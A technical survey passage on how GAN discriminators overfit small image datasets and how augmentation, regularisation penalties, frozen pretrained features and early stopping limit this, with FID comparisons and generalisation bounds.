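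DiffAugment and ADA perform about equally well. With 1,000 faces, DiffAugment's FID was 25.66 and ADA's was 21.29. With 10,000, they were 7.86 and 8.13. The baselines are harder to compare. On 1,000 faces, StyleGAN2 without either method scored 62.16 in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which included mirror images, and 100.16 in Karras and colleagues' tests, which did not.

Evaluation protocols also differ, which can distort comparisons between FIDs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022) lists FIDs of 36.02 for StyleGAN2 and 6.72 for StyleGAN2 with ADA on 10% of CIFAR-10, but the first figure compares 10,000 generated images with held-out images, while the second appears to compare 50,000 with the training set. Switching from the first protocol to the second cut the FID of Zhao and colleagues' BigGAN from 8.70 to 4.61 without any change to the model.

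Augmentation enlarges the effective dataset, but for an IPM it also shrinks the critic class. If a critic f scores randomly transformed images T(x), its average score on the image x is

f̄(x) = E_T f(T(x)).

Comparing transformed images using critics f is therefore the same as comparing the original images using the averaged critics f̄. If the transformation is invertible in the sense above and F can separate any two distributions, the averaged critics can too. But for f̄ to single out one training image, f must score most of that image's transformed versions highly. An unrestricted critic could do this, but a network with a fixed number of weights would have to store far more than it would without the transformations.

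*Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2025) augments the training data in a network's feature space instead of changing pixels.

### Smaller and more tightly limited discriminators

Karras and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning each of several limits on the discriminator, then compared them with ADA. The table lists average FIDs on faces. Dropout randomly disturbs the network's internal values, and the same control loop set its strength in this comparison.

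| Method | 2,000 images | 10,000 images | 140,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 baseline | 78.80 | 30.73 | 3.66 |
| Spectral normalisation | 88.71 | 38.58 | 4.60 |
| WGAN-GP | 79.19 | 35.68 | 6.54 |
| Adaptive dropout | 67.23 | 23.33 | 4.16 |
| ADA | 16.49 | 8.29 | 3.88 |

Neither spectral normalisation nor WGAN-GP improved on the baseline at any size. Making the discriminator smaller was also generally harmful and did not prevent overfitting.

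Zhao and colleagues found more benefit from smaller networks. On 10% of CIFAR-10, reducing BigGAN to a quarter of its channels improved the FID from 39.78 to 29.02. They shrank the generator as well as the discriminator, so the improvement may not come from the discriminator class alone. DiffAugment lowered the FID of the same small network to 21.57.

### LeCam regularisation

Tseng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data*, limit the discriminator's scores. They keep running averages α_R and α_F of its scores on real and generated images, and add to its loss

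λ ( E_μ (D − α_F)² + E_ν (D − α_R)² ).

This penalty pulls real scores towards the average generated score and generated scores towards the average real one. With the Wasserstein loss and two finite samples, an unrestricted discriminator maximises D − λ(D − α_F)² at each real point, so real scores settle 1/(2λ) above the generated average, α_F. With λ = 0.3, the value used in the CIFAR experiments, this gap is 1.67. Without the penalty, it could grow without limit.

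Tseng and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the generator then minimises a multiple of the LeCam divergence, the sum of (p − q)²/(p + q) over all points. They consider this divergence robust because it stays moderate even where the estimated ratio of p to q is extreme. But it is half the square of the distance that Fisher GAN defines with unrestricted critics. Like that distance, it reaches its maximum for any two samples with no point in common, so the divergence alone cannot explain better generalisation.

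The penalty helps, though less than augmentation when data are scarce. With 1,000 faces, it lowered StyleGAN2's FID from 72.07 to 63.16. ADA lowered it to 23.27, and the two together lowered it to 21.70. On 10% of CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered BigGAN's FID from 48.08 to 35.23. Unlike augmentation, it also improved results slightly on the full face collection.

*Deceive D* (2021) introduced adaptive pseudo augmentation, which also reduces the discriminator's confidence by presenting some generated images to it as real. The method adjusts how often it does this during training. Combined with ADA, it reached an FID of 18.89 on 1,000 faces. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) describes later penalties, including one on the difference between the discriminator's gradients at real and generated images.

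### Zero-centred gradient penalties

*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) identifies the labels as the source of overfitting. Generated images are labelled fake even when they are as good as real ones, so a discriminator that learns every label also learns some that are misleading.

A discriminator that overfits a small image set becomes very steep. If its scores at a real and a generated point differ by at least ε and the points are r apart, its slope is at least ε/r somewhere between them. With ε = 0.2 and r = 0.01, the slope reaches at least 20, and if ε stays fixed, it grows without limit as the points approach each other. One such gradient can dominate a batch and pull many generated samples towards the same real image, which is a form of mode collapse.

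Their remedy subtracts

λ E |∇D(x̂)|²

from the discriminator's objective, where x̂ lies at a random position on the line between a real and a generated sample. WGAN-GP uses the same lines but aims for a slope of one, so it still allows scores to differ by the full distance between two samples. Other zero-centred penalties act only at the samples, where a discriminator can be flat and still rise steeply in between.

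In a test on handwritten digits with five discriminator updates per generator update, a GAN with the new penalty produced recognisable digits after 1,000 iterations, while GANs with other penalties or none had learned nothing after 10,000. On ImageNet, the new penalty gave a consistently higher Inception Score than a zero-centred penalty applied at the samples. The most direct evidence of better generalisation is a small test with two Gaussians, in which the discriminator trained with the new penalty came closest to the theoretical optimum.

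In high dimensions, this penalty may only shrink the scores of a critic that memorises the training set. For example, a convex critic can score each training point on the sphere 0.88 and other points zero. Along the line from a training point to a generated one, its slope is one for the first 88% of the way and zero afterwards. If we multiply this critic by s, the Wasserstein term is 0.88s and the penalty is 0.88λs². Their difference is largest at s = 1/(2λ), which is 0.05 for λ = 10. The scaled critic still separates the training points from all others.

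Penalties applied only at real samples can also help with small datasets, although Thanh-Tung and colleagues argue that such penalties cannot make the discriminator generalise. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on 10% of CIFAR-10, making StyleGAN2's default penalty 10,000 times stronger improved the FID from 34.05 to 26.87, while DiffAugment achieved 14.50. Tseng and colleagues found that a similar penalty improved BigGAN on 20% of CIFAR-10 but made it worse on the full set.

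### Frozen pretrained features

Another way to restrict the discriminator is to build it on fixed features from a network trained on other images. The discriminator then has the form D(x) = h(F(x)), where F computes the features and training changes only h. This limits the class to functions of those features, but it also brings in information from a second dataset.

Freeze-D freezes only the layers closest to the image in a pretrained discriminator. Karras and colleagues tested it on 1,336 faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum of Art and on 1,944 images of breast tissue. The table gives the KID multiplied by 1,000. All the GANs started from one trained on face photographs.

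| Method | Art faces | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 3.16 | 18.07 |
| Pretraining and Freeze-D | 2.05 | 6.94 |
| Pretraining and ADA | 0.81 | 3.36 |
| All three | 1.33 | 1.91 |

Freezing helped without augmentation, but training still eventually diverged. For the art faces, training from scratch scored 35.66 without augmentation and 2.41 with ADA, so ADA alone helped slightly more than pretraining alone.

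Projected GAN goes further and builds its discriminators entirely on the frozen features of an image classifier. The FID also relies on such features, which could give the method an unfair advantage, but its developers found the same ranking of GANs when they used the KID or computed the FID from several other networks.

### Training time as a limit on capacity

A discriminator with enough capacity to memorise the data may not be trained long enough to do so. Thanh-Tung and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer can separate m generated from n real points by a fixed margin with about d(m + n) weights, where d is the dimension of the data. For 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images at CIFAR-10's size, this is about 300 million weights, though deep networks may need far fewer.

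As generated samples approach real ones, the gradient with respect to the discriminator's weights shrinks, so restoring the margin between real and generated samples takes more steps. If the discriminator learns at the same rate as the generator and gets a fixed number of updates per generator update, it falls behind. Thanh-Tung and colleagues proved this for linear discriminators. A much higher learning rate for the discriminator can remove the protection that this lag provides.

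Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, analysed a simplified GAN over its whole training. They replaced the generator by a density p that training can change freely, so any generalisation must come from the discriminator. The discriminator belongs to a kernel space and pays a penalty for its squared norm. If it is always optimal, the loss is half the squared MMD, and the density changes at the rate

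dp/dt = k ∗ (μ̂_n − p),

where k ∗ means averaging with the kernel k.

This equation shows why stopping early helps. If averaging with the kernel multiplies a pattern by κ, then by time t the discriminator has learned a share 1 − e^(−κt) of that pattern. At t = 10, it has learned almost all of a broad pattern with κ = 1 but only 1% of a fine one with κ = 0.001. By t = 10,000, it has learned almost all of both. The fine patterns, which the discriminator learns last, carry the information about where individual training points are.

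Yang and E bound the Wasserstein distance W₂ between the learned distribution and μ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

√d × ( A/√t + t × (4√(2 log 2d) + √(2 log(2/δ))) / √n ),

where A is the kernel norm of the difference between the true and the initial density. The first term falls as training fits the data, and the second grows as it fits the sampling noise. Choosing t in proportion to n^(1/3) balances them and gives an error of order n^(−1/6), ignoring the factors that depend on d. If training continues indefinitely, p converges to the training sample. Yang and E (2020), in *Generalization and Memorization*, had found similar behaviour in a model without a discriminator.

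The exponent does not depend on the dimension, but the bound is weak for images. With d = 3,072, n = 50,000, A = 1 and 95% confidence, the best stopping time is about 3.2 and the bound is 46, while the largest distance between two points in the unit cube is about 55. Lowering the bound to a tenth of that distance would take about 17 billion images, and A may be far larger than 1.

The discriminator class still matters. Training by steepest descent on the squared Wasserstein distance would move p along the most direct path to the sample, and Yang and E argue that no point on this path would escape the curse of dimensionality. In their view, early stopping works because the neural net distance responds only weakly to missing variety, which Arora and colleagues saw as a flaw.

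Their curve of error against time resembles the FID curves of real GANs. However, long training in the simplified model reproduces the sample, whereas Karras and colleagues observed that the generator's gradients lost detail and training diverged.

Published comparisons often include early stopping. Zhao and colleagues report the best FID reached during each run, so the benefit of DiffAugment is in addition to that of early stopping. However, they chose the stopping point for faces using the full collection of 70,000 photographs, which someone with only 1,000 could not do.

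### R3GAN and discriminators for diffusion models

R3GAN, a simplified GAN published in 2025 as a modern baseline, compares real and generated images in pairs and applies zero-centred gradient penalties at both. By Thanh-Tung and colleagues' argument, such penalties at the samples do not prevent memorisation. R3GAN's published training code also applies random transformations to the discriminator's inputs, as ADA does.

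Discriminators also help speed up diffusion models, which need many steps to produce an image. Distillation trains a faster generator to imitate the diffusion model, and some methods add a discriminator to keep the generator's images sharp. This discriminator often uses frozen features from a pretrained vision network or from the diffusion model itself. If it compares the generator's images with the diffusion model's instead of with photographs, the diffusion model can produce as many new images as training needs.

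The method that Husain and colleagues analysed corrects a finished diffusion model by multiplying its density at x by D(x)/(1 − D(x)), where D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. An estimate of 0.75, for example, triples the density. If the discriminator has memorised the training images, this factor becomes very large near them and small elsewhere, so the correction moves the model towards copying them.

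For a discriminator set H whose scores never exceed B in absolute value, their error bound amounts to

d_H(μ, ν′) ≤ d_H(μ̂_n, ν′) + 2R_n(H) + 2B √(log(1/δ) / (2n)),

where ν′ is the corrected model and R_n(H) the Rademacher complexity of H. (The paper omits the factor 2 before R_n(H), which its definition of the complexity requires.) The theorem assumes that adding a constant to any member of H gives another member, which would make both B and R_n(H) infinite. Constants do not affect differences in average score, so the bound still makes sense if functions that differ only by a constant count as one.

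Husain and colleagues recommend regularising the discriminators, rather than making them as expressive as possible, to keep the complexity term small. They report no experiments, so they do not measure overfitting. In diffusion models, the discriminator compares noisy versions of real and generated images at every noise level. Strong noise acts as augmentation by making the two sets overlap, but the discriminator can still memorise individual images at the lowest noise levels.
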